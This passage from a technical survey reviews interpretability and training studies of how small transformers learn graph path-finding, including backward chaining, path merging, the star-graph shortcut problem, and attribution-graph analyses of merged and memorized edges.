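The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from using information about it. Brinkmann and colleagues found that each register tends to start from the same node label. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from the node labelled 6, and switches to another if 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. Because the labels are random, a register's usual starting node lies on the required path only by chance. Having several registers with different usual starting nodes makes a useful overlap with that path more likely.

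A linear probe on the registers after layer 4 recovered the expected partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues had derived those expected paths from the attention patterns, so the probe mainly confirms that the attended labels reach the registers. Patching gives better evidence that the model uses this information. The researchers replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with activations from another tree and measured the logit difference at nodes with more than one child, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. Patching had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

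Even on long paths, the prediction depended on both the registers and a heuristic that looks one step ahead. The heads in layers 5 and 6 implement this heuristic by attending to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each of these edges raises the logit of its start node and lowers the logit of its end node, and each node already on the path lowers its own logit.

At S in the two-branch graph, the heads therefore skip S-A1 and S-B1. A2 and A3 each start one of the remaining edges and end another, so the effects roughly cancel. A4 and B4 only end edges, which makes them less likely to be chosen, while A1 and B1 only start edges and become more likely by the same amount. The heuristic alone therefore can't choose between A1 and B1, though it would correctly reject B1 if B1 were a leaf. In random 16-node trees, long paths have fewer side branches, so the heuristic does better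 on them.

The heuristic may also help on short paths. After backward chaining, the final position holds A3, A2 and A1, and the model still has to output A1. Favouring the children of S would separate A1 from the other two. This is a conjecture, because Brinkmann and colleagues describe the heuristic only as a fallback.

### Reconstructing a computation from attention weights

Saparov and colleagues studied directed acyclic graphs, which have no cycles but, unlike trees, can have nodes with several parents. Their model also has six layers with one attention head each, and its hidden dimension is 16. It has no causal mask and outputs only the next node. To simplify the analysis, they gave each label and each position its own slot in the input vector, so they could change one without affecting the other. Prompts have up to 128 tokens and 41 nodes. The model answered almost perfectly at every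 lookahead up to 20 after training on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless.

They then rebuilt the computation for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight at the final position to zero, and in a separate test to the largest weight in its row. Keep the weight if either change lowers the logit of the model's answer by more than 0.4.
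3. Repeat this in all earlier layers. Keep a weight if changing it sufficiently alters an attention weight already kept in the last layer, or if it lowers the answer's logit by more than 0.4.
4. For every weight kept, find out which labels and positions made the head link those two tokens. To do this, replace one node label with a label that isn't in the prompt, or set one position's embedding to zero, and measure the change in the match between query and key.
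5. Starting at the first layer, rebuild the chain of operations. Discard any operation that the preceding ones can't account for or that has no route to the output.

Step 2 raises weights as well as removing them because, in some layers, a token attends strongly to every other token except one. The low weight on that one token carries the information.

Most analyses of attention show which positions a head links. Step 4 also asks why it links them. Suppose position j reads from position i, with query $Q_j$ and key $K_i$. After changing a label or position, one computes a new query $\tilde{Q}_j$ and keeps the feature if

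$$\left|\tilde{Q}_jK_i^\top - Q_jK_i^\top\right| > \frac{\sqrt{d}}{10},$$

where d is the model's dimension. The change must also go in the right direction, so a strong attention weight has to become weaker. The same test with a changed key shows which features matter at position i. During these tests, the attention weights of earlier layers stay fixed, as does the set of values that the ReLUs turn to zero.

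Step 5 has a strict rule for including operations. For example, the position of A1 might read from the position of A2 in layer 2 because both contain the label A2. The reconstruction includes this operation only if it already includes an explanation of how the label A2 got into A1's vector in layer 1.

### Path merging

Saparov and colleagues suspected that the model searches from all nodes at once by path merging. In their version, each position reads from a node at the edge of its set rather than from every node in the set. A set can also list the nodes that lead to a given node instead of the nodes reachable from it.

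The table compares this with backward chaining on the two-branch graph. For path merging it assumes the largest possible merge in every layer.

| After layer | Backward chaining: final position | Path merging: position of A1 | Path merging: position of B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A4 | A1, A2 | B1, B2 |
| 2 | A4, A3 | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3 |
| 3 | A4, A3, A2 | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| 4 | A4, A3, A2, A1 | complete | complete |

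After layer 3, A1's set contains the goal and B1's doesn't, and a later layer can carry this result to the final position. The advantage over backward chaining is small on this graph, but it grows with longer branches. If the branches had length 16, backward chaining would need 16 layers to reach A1, whereas A1's set would contain the goal after five.

To test the hypothesis, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation for 2,000 prompts, 100 for each lookahead. They kept two kinds of operation, path merges and copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. They counted a prompt as explained if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token in the first layer to the final position in the last layer. In the two-branch graph, all five nodes from S to A4 would have to meet this condition.

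Path merging explained almost all prompts in the trained models. The procedure did not find the algorithm in an untrained model with random weights, so it doesn't find merges in just any network. This control doesn't show how the procedure would classify a trained model that searches by some other method. The samples are also fairly small, so even if all 100 prompts at some lookahead fit path merging, up to about 3 percent of such prompts could still be exceptions.

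Many of the merges were not what Saparov and colleagues call maximal, meaning that they did not join the largest sets available in that layer. If A1 holds {A1, A2}, reading from a position where A2 holds {A2, A3} is maximal, but reading from one where A2 holds only itself is not. The model had more layers than it needed for the graphs that fit in its input, so training did not require every merge to be maximal. Saparov and colleagues think this is why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also solve lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none higher.

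The model therefore doesn't double its range at every layer, although the algorithm would allow it. Its range must still grow faster than one edge per layer, because the model solves lookaheads of 20, and six layers adding one edge each could cover at most twelve edges even if the search ran from both ends.

### How different the two circuits are

The model Brinkmann and colleagues studied traces a path back from the goal, but its registers also search from several nodes before the goal appears. The last layers then join the results, which Brinkmann and colleagues call path merging. This partly resembles computing reachable sets for every node, but only some positions take part, and each one adds a single edge per layer until the final joining.

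Some of the difference comes from the type of graph. Every node in a tree has at most one parent, so the nodes that can reach A4 are exactly those on the path from the root to it, and storing the path is the same as storing the set of ancestors. In an acyclic graph where nodes can have several parents, a backward search branches, so a single path is no longer enough.

Backward search also takes little computation on trees. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which studies how language models plan on star graphs, describes it as the most efficient strategy. A forward search has to either track every branch at once or try them one by one, which can take many more steps.

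The causal mask probably matters too, since it lets only late positions attend to the entire graph. This is consistent with Brinkmann and colleagues' description of registers, many of which are near the end of the edge list. Without a mask, every node's position can collect a set. Saparov and colleagues also trained models with a causal mask, but they reconstructed the computation only for models without one, so their results can't isolate the mask's effect.

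*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* comes closer to a direct comparison, pairing a causal next-token model with a diffusion model built on the same architecture. The diffusion model can attend in both directions and fills in the missing path over several passes. On star graphs, it worked from the goal back to the start and needed far fewer training examples than the next-token model as the graphs grew. But when both models had to predict only the first node after the start, they needed about the same number. The diffusion model's advantage therefore seems to come from filling in the easy end of the path, near the goal, first. Attention in both directions doesn't appear to make the search within a single pass much easier to learn, though the models also differ in training objective. The number of examples each model needs also doesn't reveal its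 circuits.

The training objective can change the circuit even when the mask stays the same. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained causal models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. They examined a two-layer model on a star graph with two branches of two edges each. If the branches are S-A1-A2 and S-B1-B2 and the goal is A2, the first layer attends to A2 and the second finds the edge that leads to it, which gives A1. A model with the same architecture but ordinary next-token training showed no such pattern and failed the task. The researchers restricted some of the two-layer model's weights to make the pattern clear, but they found similar attention patterns in a standard model with eight layers and eight heads.

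Brinkmann and colleagues found that a model learned backward chaining from ordinary next-token training. This is likely because their trees can branch at several points along the path. After the first step on a star graph, the model can just copy the next node from the edge list, but on these trees copying is not always enough.

It's also possible that each group found the algorithm it was looking for. Saparov and colleagues rebuild the computation without assuming an algorithm, but they assume one when they classify the operations, and they accept merges of any size. A deduction head that extends A4 to A3 joins a very small set to a single edge, so it would probably count as a non-maximal path merge. On short paths, a model that only did backward chaining might therefore pass the test for path merging. But it couldn't solve lookaheads of 20 with six layers, so the two algorithms can be distinguished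 on larger graphs.

The reverse mistake is less likely. If layer 3 of Brinkmann and colleagues' model copied several ancestors, replacing its output with the output from a tree that shares only one of those ancestors would insert wrong nodes and should damage the prediction. The replacement did almost no damage, so either the head copied only one node or later layers did not use the others. The two models therefore seem to work differently, but neither group applied its test to the other's model. Doing so would separate the effect of the method from the effects of graph type and masking.

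### Degree, rings and distance

A third study, *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026), covers tasks other than path-finding. It used activation patching, attention maps and linear probes on an encoder, a transformer whose positions can attend in both directions. The encoder's input contains a token for each node and each edge. The edge S-A1 is a single token, so unlike the path-finding models, this model doesn't have to join two separate labels first.

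In all three tasks, the model starts from local structure. Its early layers contain information resembling each node's degree, the number of edges attached to it. When the task is to count those edges, the model uses this information directly.

The ring task is to determine whether a node lies on a closed loop. According to the conference abstract of *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, the model collects evidence that nodes are not on a ring and has no circuit for detecting cycles. A node's degree would be useful evidence. In the two-branch graph, A4 has only one edge, so it can't lie on a ring. But degree alone isn't enough, because a node in the middle of a chain between two rings has two edges and lies on neither ring. A method based on such evidence could therefore be a shortcut, depending on how much of the graph it uses.

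Shortest-path distance is the closest of the three tasks to path finding. According to the conference abstract, early layers process local structure, a single head copies information about neighbouring nodes, and later layers refine an estimate of the distance. In the summary on LG AI Research's site, Shin and colleagues describe a single head in the middle of the network whose behaviour resembles selecting a breadth-first search tree (the tree formed by exploring a graph outward, one step at a time). The two descriptions probably refer to the same head, but copying information about neighbours is a much weaker claim than selecting a search tree. The patching evidence for a single important head is compatible with both claims.

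Shin and colleagues also found that heads with weak preferences when training used a fixed node order developed distinct roles when training shuffled the order. A circuit may therefore be easy to describe partly because of the training set-up.

### What counts as explained

The two path-finding studies measure success differently. Brinkmann and colleagues report causal scrubbing scores, while Saparov and colleagues report the share of prompts with a complete chain of merges. A high value on one measure doesn't imply a high value on the other.

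A complete chain can exist alongside other computations that also affect the answer. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their model may use additional algorithms or heuristics on some prompts. Their criterion doesn't require the model to answer correctly when only the identified operations remain. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of a transformer that produces two-digit answers, tests this by blocking the attention links outside the proposed circuit and checking whether the model still gets both digits right. Even so, it describes the result as a sufficient circuit, "not a formally minimal or unique one".

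Both path-finding accounts mostly concern attention. They describe how A3 or a set of reachable nodes gets to a position, but don't detail how the feed-forward blocks process it there. In path merging, for instance, some component has to detect that A1's set contains the goal and raise A1's logit accordingly.

Brinkmann and colleagues' circuit covers only one edge order, although the model's 99.7 percent accuracy is for shuffled edge lists. Their preliminary observations suggest that the model uses similar mechanisms with different registers for other orders. Saparov and colleagues analysed a wider range of graphs, but by their formula, analysing one prompt with 128 tokens and 41 node labels takes about 17 million forward passes. That is feasible for a model with six small layers, but not for a large language model.

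## Training experiments: when models learn search and when they learn shortcuts

Brinkmann, Saparov and their colleagues traced circuits in models that had all learned to search. Models with very similar architectures often don't, sometimes only because they were trained on different graphs. In the best-known case, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on star graphs until the models fitted every training example, but on new graphs of the same shape they still picked the first branch at random.

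### How next-token training loses the signal for the first step

Standard training uses teacher forcing, which means that the input always contains the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model itself would have written. In the two-branch graph, this produces four predictions after S:

| Path so far in the input | Node to predict | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| S | A1 | The whole chain back from A4 |
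| S A1 | A2 | The edge that starts with A1 |
| S A1 A2 | A3 | The edge that starts with A2 |
| S A1 A2 A3 | A4 | The edge that starts with A3 |

The last three rows need only an induction circuit, which transformers learn quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. Once a model has learned to copy, only the first row still provides a training signal for finding the path back from the goal.

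One label per graph is a weak signal for learning a chain of lookups. Suppose that at each step the model could apply any of five operations, such as finding the current node in the edge list and reading the token one, two or three places before it. Getting from A4 to A1 takes three steps, so there are 5³ = 125 possible sequences. On a branch of length 10 there are 5⁹, or about two million. If one operation is wrong, the chain ends at an arbitrary node, and the loss is no lower for having the other operations right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first node alone takes exponential time under assumptions of this kind. Gradient descent on a real transformer might get some signal from partly correct sequences, so the proof explains why the task is hard better than it shows that no transformer can learn it.

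For each graph shape, the researchers used 200,000 examples with labels drawn from 100 numbers. They tested a small GPT-style model trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention. On graphs with d branches, all three reached an accuracy of about 1/d. To check for the cheat, the researchers put a random neighbour of the start into the output and let the model continue. The model followed that branch to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

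Even small models solved the problem when they wrote the path in reverse, from A4 to S. But each step is then a single lookup, so this doesn't show that a model can do the search in one forward pass. A second variant, teacherless training, replaced the correct earlier nodes with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph and the query. The pretrained GPT-2 became accurate on the later nodes first, as one would expect if it was extending a backward chain one edge at a time. In most settings, however, the models could not even fit the training data.

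### Why removing the cheat is not enough

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) trained GPT-style models to output only the first node, so they had nothing to copy. The models still failed in all eleven runs for every number of branches from two to five. The copying shortcut therefore blocks search only indirectly, by removing the training signal that the later nodes would otherwise provide, as Bachmann and Nagarajan also hold.

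Overfitting also contributes to the problem. With 100 labels and nine nodes, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of a labelled two-branch graph and a goal. A training set of two million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so a model can fit the data through accidental correlations between labels. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal. This reduced overfitting in GPT-style models on graphs with three or more branches, but none of the models learned the task when the edges were shuffled.

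Models without a causal mask did better. With the extra copies, a larger encoder-only model succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the number of branches. But it was trained to fill in masked path nodes, so both the mask and the training objective differed from the GPT-style runs.

GPT-style models succeeded in every run when the query came first and each branch's edges stayed together in order. They probably used a shortcut. With this ordering, the first node of a branch is always the same distance before its last node in the list, so a model can find the first node from the last node's position without following any edges.

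### Training on smaller pieces of the search

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that GPT-style models can learn the task with shuffled edges. The models had eight layers and saw up to 100 million newly generated graphs. Without further changes they still failed on graphs of nine nodes, the size of the two-branch example. Several separate changes made small star graphs learnable:

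- Hide some of the earlier path nodes or replace them with random ones. If S, A1 and A2 are hidden, the model can find A3 with one lookup back from A4.
- Train the model to rank all remaining path nodes at every step: A1 above A2, A2 above A3, and all of them above the other branch.
- Let the query name any node on the branch as the goal. With A2 as the goal, A1 is one lookup away.
- Mix shorter and longer branches in the training data.
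- Train on trees that split again along the path to the goal, then test on star graphs.

According to Frydenlund, these changes all supply easier parts of the same backward search. A model can learn to get from A4 to A3 before it has to get from A4 to A1. Several of the changes leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so preventing it isn't necessary. The trees are the most surprising case, since models learned to solve star graphs by training on trees after failing to learn from star graphs themselves.

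Frydenlund had models list the first and last node of every branch as a pair before writing the path. The models found the first nodes, which are next to the start, and the last nodes, which appear only once in the edge list. But they could not match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them doesn't require choosing a branch, so the hard part seems to be following a chain of edges rather than choosing which branch to take.

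All of the changes became less reliable as the branches grew longer or more numerous, and small details of the set-up also affected the results. For example, letting the query name any node on the branch worked in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the query at the end. Such details may explain why Frydenlund got this change to work when *The Belief State Transformer* had reported that it failed.

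### Changing the objective but not the data

Huang and colleagues kept the data and the transformer's main layers the same and changed what the model had to predict. On star graphs with two branches of five nodes, models trained only to predict the next node stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data they were given. Models also trained to predict the node after that reached 100 percent with 500,000 examples. At test time, both kinds of model generated one node at a time.

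Their analysis of a simplified two-layer model suggests why. Suppose a graph has branches S-A1-A2 and S-B1-B2, and the prompt ends in `A2 S`, the goal followed by the start. For backward chaining, each position in the first layer must read from the one before it, so that the final position receives the goal A2 and the end of each edge receives its start. Before training, the second layer averages over all positions, so the next-token loss rewards the first layer for attending wherever A1 might be. A1 is somewhere in the edge list but never directly before the final S, because the goal is there. The gradient therefore pushes attention away from the preceding position.

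The added objective has the opposite effect. Its output is computed directly from the first layer and has to predict A2, which always comes directly before S. The first layer learns to attend to that position, and the second layer can then learn to find the edge that ends in A2. The proof trains the two layers one after the other and fixes some weights in advance. But suitable weights exist under either objective, so the failure comes from optimization, to which Noroozizadeh and colleagues also attribute it.

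Training models to predict several tokens at once doesn't reliably fix the problem in larger graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several training objectives on star graphs with five branches of length 5. Models that predicted four tokens at once failed, and only training on the order of upcoming tokens, which is similar to Frydenlund's ranking, gave perfect accuracy.

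Huang and colleagues also changed the graphs to binary trees in which every intermediate node on the path has two outgoing edges, so copying the next node no longer works. Next-token training then improved with more data, although training on several tokens still worked better in most settings. This supports the explanation that Brinkmann and colleagues' model learned backward chaining from next-token training because its trees branch repeatedly.

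### Naive, star and balanced graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained the same six-layer model on three kinds of graph. Each model saw 883 million examples.

To generate a naive graph, they put the nodes in a random order and give each node one to four earlier nodes as parents. The chance of one parent is 5/8, and the chances of two, three and four are 1/8 each. They then pick a random start and goal, and discard the graph if no path connects them.

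These graphs rarely need a long search because a new node is as likely to attach near the beginning as near the end. If every node had one parent, the last of 41 nodes would be about 4.3 steps from the first on average. Extra parents create shorter routes, and the start is usually not the first node. A high lookahead also requires a second, equally long path from the start that shares no other node with the correct one. The probability of a lookahead therefore falls exponentially as it grows.

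For the star graphs, they drew the number of branches and their length uniformly. The balanced graphs start from a chosen lookahead L:

1. Build a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Add one or more wrong branches at the start, each with L or L + 1 edges.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start.
4. Connect further nodes to the graph, with up to three parents and three children each, favouring nodes that already have many edges.

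L is uniform over the training set, so long searches are as common as short ones. With 41 nodes, L can be at most 20, because the start node and two chains of 20 nodes use all 41.

The model trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in its training data, such as 5. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three types of graph. Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation only for models trained on balanced graphs, so their results don't show what the model trained on naive graphs does when it fails at longer searches.

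Frydenlund attributes the success of these models to the mixture of graph shapes and lengths, which includes short searches that are parts of longer ones. This explanation fits the star-graph result, since the model learned star graphs without any change to the objective. But Saparov and colleagues also used no causal mask and far more examples than Frydenlund, so the mixture may not be the only reason.

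Models trained on balanced data still searched only to a limited range. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 reached only 14. It had the same architecture as the model that reached 20, so its limit came from training, not the number of layers.

### Composing edges and counting degrees

Ye and colleagues explain mathematically how training data can favour a shortcut. They study connectivity in undirected graphs using the disentangled transformer. With L layers, this model can handle distances of up to 3^L, which they call its capacity.

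Renaming the nodes of a graph should change only the names in the answer. If each layer respects this symmetry and has no negative weights, its weight matrix must have the form

$$W_\ell = P_\ell \otimes I_n + Q_\ell \otimes J_n,$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix and $J_n$ is the n × n matrix of ones. In other words, $W_\ell$ consists of n × n blocks, and each block is a multiple of $I_n$ plus a multiple of $J_n$. The small matrices $P_\ell$ and $Q_\ell$ contain these multiples.

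The two parts act as separate channels. In the first layer, where the input includes the adjacency matrix A, they contribute these terms to the attention scores:

$$A I_n A^\top = A^2, \qquad A J_n A^\top = d\,d^\top.$$

The entry of $A^2$ for nodes i and j counts the nodes within one step of both, so this channel composes edges. In the other term, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one for the node itself. The entry for i and j is just $d_i d_j$, which doesn't depend on whether any path joins them. Two chains of ten nodes and two cliques of ten nodes (groups in which every node is joined to every other) show the difference:

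| Pair of nodes | Connected | Edge-composing score | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clique | Yes | 10 | 100 |
| Different cliques | No | 0 | 100 |
| Same chain, two steps apart, neither at an end | Yes | 1 | 9 |
| Different chains, neither at an end | No | 0 | 9 |

The degree score is still useful on typical random graphs, because nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to the same large component.

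Which channel wins depends on the errors that remain during training. Ye and colleagues convert the final score z of a pair into a probability $\varphi = 1 - e^{-\alpha z}$, where α is a positive constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is

$$\alpha \ \text{ for an unconnected pair}, \qquad -\alpha\,\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi} \ \text{ for a connected pair}.$$

Training lowers the scores of unconnected pairs with constant force. It raises the scores of connected pairs with a force that disappears as the score φ approaches 1. When all distances are within capacity, the edge-composing channel can bring the score of every connected pair close to 1, leaving the downward force on unconnected pairs. Only the degree channel gives those pairs a positive score, so that channel shrinks.

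Suppose a two-layer model is given two connected nodes that are 12 steps apart. The edge-composing channel gives them a score of zero, which only the degree channel can raise. If φ is 0.01, the upward force on this pair is 99α, equal to the downward force from 99 unconnected pairs. With enough connected pairs this far apart in the training data, the degree channel grows.

The degree channel provably vanishes if the penalty from disconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones. The proof assumes the symmetric form and nonnegative weights, but when Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model on random eight-node graphs without these constraints, its weights still came close to that form. Both channels grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, then the degree channel's share fell.

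### Restricting the training graphs

The standard two-layer transformer was almost perfect on random 20-node graphs but failed on graphs made of two ten-node chains. It also failed on graphs made of two ten-node cliques. Its training graphs contained each possible edge with probability 0.08. The clique graphs were not too deep for the model, because connected nodes in them are never more than one step apart. A graph counts as correct only if all 400 entries of its connectivity matrix are right, so the model could have near-zero accuracy and still get many pairs right.

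Ye and colleagues then trained the same model only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9, the largest that two layers can handle. This model generalized to the two chains and also did better on the two cliques. In a one-layer disentangled model, the same kind of restriction brought the edge-composing channel's share of the squared weights to nearly 100 percent.

Training graphs that are too easy also cause problems. A one-layer model has a capacity of 3. When trained on graphs with diameters of at most 2, it solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones. With diameters up to 4, it struggled on both. A limit of 3 worked best overall. Training can include some graphs beyond capacity without harm. The disentangled model remained perfect on two-chain graphs as long as the edge-composing channel held more than roughly 90 percent of the squared weights.

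The balanced graphs and the restriction both improved results by matching the depth of the search to the model, which helps to explain why they seem to call for opposite changes. Random graphs were too shallow for Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model, which needed more long searches. Ye and colleagues' two-layer model needed fewer long paths, which can occur in their 20-node graphs because nodes have only about 1.5 neighbours on average.

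Restricting the data helps the standard transformer as well as the simplified model, and the limit of 9 steps for two layers also holds in both, but the two-channel explanation may not. Ye and colleagues measured the channels only in disentangled models, while a standard transformer has feed-forward blocks and adds the output of each layer to the same vector. The standard transformer's success on chains and cliques suggests that it composes edges, but they didn't identify the circuit. Their models also receive the adjacency matrix directly, so we don't know whether the restriction would help a model that has to assemble a directed graph from a shuffled edge list.

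### How much the data decides

Changing only the training data can change what a model learns. Saparov and colleagues changed only the graphs and got models with very different search ranges. Ye and colleagues removed a shortcut by discarding some of the training graphs.

But the effect of a given dataset depends on the architecture. A distance of 12 exceeds the capacity of a two-layer model but not of a three-layer one, so the same graph could favour the shortcut in the first and edge composition in the second. The causal mask also matters, because it lets information move only forward through the edge list. In Frydenlund's 2025 experiments, GPT-style models could learn the unmodified star task when each branch's edges appeared in an order that suited this constraint, with earlier edges in the path listed first, even if edges from other branches came in between. Huang and colleagues' experiments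 show that the training objective matters too.

The capacity explanation also doesn't fully account for results with deeper models. A three-layer model can handle distances up to 27, and no distance in a 20-node graph exceeds 19. Every random graph in the original training set is therefore within its capacity, so by this explanation it should learn to compose edges. Yet Ye and colleagues report that adding layers didn't help. They suggest that deeper models also need training graphs near their own, larger capacity. That would explain a failure on distances longer than those in training, but a two-layer model trained on the restricted graphs, whose diameters were at most 9, still learned to solve the chains. Some other property of deeper models or their training must contribute.

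Whether a model learns the task also depends on chance. In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, the smaller encoder-only model with extra copies of each graph learned the three-branch task in 5 of 11 runs. The 11 runs differed only in their random seeds.

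## Attribution graphs and weight inspection: merged tokens and memorized edges

The circuits for backward chaining and path merging each come from a model trained on a single task. Dai and colleagues look for an explanation that covers several tasks, and conclude in a workshop paper on circuit tracing that small GPT-style models use token merging and structural memorization both to find paths and to find patterns. Structural memorization is the recall of edges learned in training instead of read from the prompt.

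### Building the attribution graphs

The models were trained on prompts that each show a small part of a larger backbone graph. All the models have five layers, and most have a width of 96. Density here means the share of all possible edges that the backbone contains.

| Task | Backbone nodes | Density | Nodes in a prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path finding | 50 | 0.4 | Up to 10 | 99% |
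| Path finding, large graph | 3,000 | 0.002 | Up to 10 | 96% |
| Path finding with a letter attached to each node | 30 | 0.2 | Up to 5 | 94% |
| Substructure extraction (listing every triangle, for example) | 100 | 0.1 | Up to 5 | 92% |

They then followed the method of *Circuit Tracing* and trained cross-layer transcoders. For a transcoder that covers a single block, *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss as

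$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ contains its feature activations. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the block, and the second pushes most features to zero. In the attribution graphs, Dai and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges above chosen thresholds.

Dai and colleagues' transcoders, listed with a size of 192, may be too small to separate the features cleanly. GPT-2's feed-forward blocks are four times as wide as the model, which would be 384 neurons here. If the small models keep that ratio, the transcoder has fewer features than the block has neurons, so one feature may still represent several things.

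### Two merged edges

In the main example, the shortest path from node 4 to node 7 is 4-5-7. The model has already written 4 and has to predict 5. The attribution graph connects this prediction to the tokens of two edges in the prompt, (4, 5) and (5, 7). Dai and colleagues conclude that the model merges these edges to identify 5 as the next step towards 7.

To measure how common this is across a dataset, they use the score

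$$S_E = \frac{N_{\text{select}}}{N_{\text{pred}}},$$

where $N_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of tokens that the tracer extracts and $N_{\text{select}}$ is the number of those that are evidence for the prediction. If the tracer extracted ten tokens in the example and nine belonged to the two edges, the score would be 0.9. On the graphs with letters, the score was 0.94. Of 264 merges of a full edge on that task, 3 took place in layer 1, 39 in layer 2, 222 in layer 3 and none later.

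The score works like precision, so it doesn't fall when the tracer misses a relevant token. Dai and colleagues also give no baseline, such as the score of randomly chosen tokens. Any model that reads the answer from the prompt has to use both edges, because it needs (4, 5) to find that 5 is a neighbour of 4 and (5, 7) to find that 5 leads to the goal. A high score is therefore evidence against guessing, but little evidence of how the model searches.

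At least three algorithms would merge these two edges. Backward chaining finds the edge from 5 to 7, then checks that 5 follows 4. A forward search lists the neighbours of 4 and keeps the one with an edge to 7. Path merging joins the set of nodes reachable from 5 to the edge from 4 to 5. All three need only one join on a two-edge path. They would differ on longer paths, but Dai and colleagues don't make that comparison.

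In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) trace the same 4-5-7 example in a five-layer model with 98 percent accuracy, but explain it differently. They say the model merges nodes 4 and 5 in layer 3, and the last position then receives the information that an edge joins them. This alone can't explain the prediction if 4 has other neighbours, because it leaves out the goal.

An intervention could test either account. The *circuit-tracer* software lets researchers set a feature to any value and observe the output, so they could switch off the feature for the edge (5, 7) and see whether the model stops choosing 5. Dai and colleagues report no such test for their path-finding models.

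### Later merging in denser graphs

Dai and colleagues conclude that, in path finding, merging moves to higher layers as graphs become denser. At a density of 0.4, the tracer finds many of the relevant edges in layers 1 and 2. At 0.6, the model relies more on layer 3.

Node 4 has more outgoing edges in a denser graph, so the model may need more processing to rule out wrong neighbours. The prompt is also longer, because a graph with density 0.6 has 1.5 times as many edges as one of the same size with density 0.4. With only two densities, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Longer searches are an unlikely reason, since extra edges usually create shorter routes.

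The transcoders could also cause part of the shift. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. They sometimes replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output. The penalty on active features encouraged this, presumably because an early feature that writes directly to later layers makes the features in between unnecessary. In the 4-5-7 example, a merge that the model performs in layer 3 could therefore appear in layer 1 of the attribution graph. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes led to very different circuits for the same behaviour.

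### Recalled neighbours

Because every prompt shows part of the same backbone, a model can also answer from memory. Dai and colleagues tested this with three measures. Local accuracy requires every edge of the predicted path to be in the prompt, while exist accuracy only requires every edge to be in the backbone. For global accuracy, the model receives just the start and goal and has to give a correct backbone path.

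With a backbone of ten nodes, they randomly removed 40 or 60 percent of the edges from each prompt. The model reached 100 percent global accuracy early in training, while its local accuracy rose more slowly, so it learned the whole backbone before it learned to use only the edges in the prompt. With 50 nodes, the order was different, and global accuracy improved more slowly than before while local accuracy improved more quickly. Exist accuracy was still higher than local accuracy, so some answers used edges that were in the backbone but not in the prompt. Because the prompt in this version included every edge between the selected nodes, those answers must have passed through nodes that weren't in the prompt.

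The model also produced correct paths of more than ten steps after training on paths of three to five. This is not strong evidence of planning, because in a random 50-node graph with the densities Dai and colleagues used, 0.2 and 0.4, most pairs of nodes are at most two edges apart, so a path of ten edges is usually a detour. They suggest that the model follows likely edges instead of the shortest route.

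To find where the model stores the edges, they gave it a single node from the 3,000-node graph and traced its next-token predictions. Nodes in this graph have about six neighbours on average. For node 331, the embedding (the token's initial vector) and the first layers were enough to recall neighbour 1381, but recalling neighbour 1203 took contributions from every layer.

The study compared models of width 96 and width 192. Both recalled few false neighbours, and their overall recall was similar. In the wider model, the embedding alone captured all of a node's neighbours, whereas the narrower model spread them more evenly across its layers. Width therefore affected where the model stored edges more than how many it stored. This was the study's only comparison of model sizes, and it covered two widths at a fixed depth, so it doesn't show whether the pattern continues in larger models. The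 test prompt also contained no edges, so the results don't measure how much memory contributes when the same edges are in the input.

### Reading edges and reachability from the weights

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies memorized graphs without transcoders. Its models learn one fixed directed graph from example paths. Each training sequence gives the start, the goal and then a path between them. At test time, the model receives a new start and goal and has to write a path.

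An ideal solution needs two tables. The adjacency table records which nodes follow the current node, and the reachability table records which nodes can reach the goal. The next node must appear in both. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can store both tables if its width roughly equals the number of nodes.

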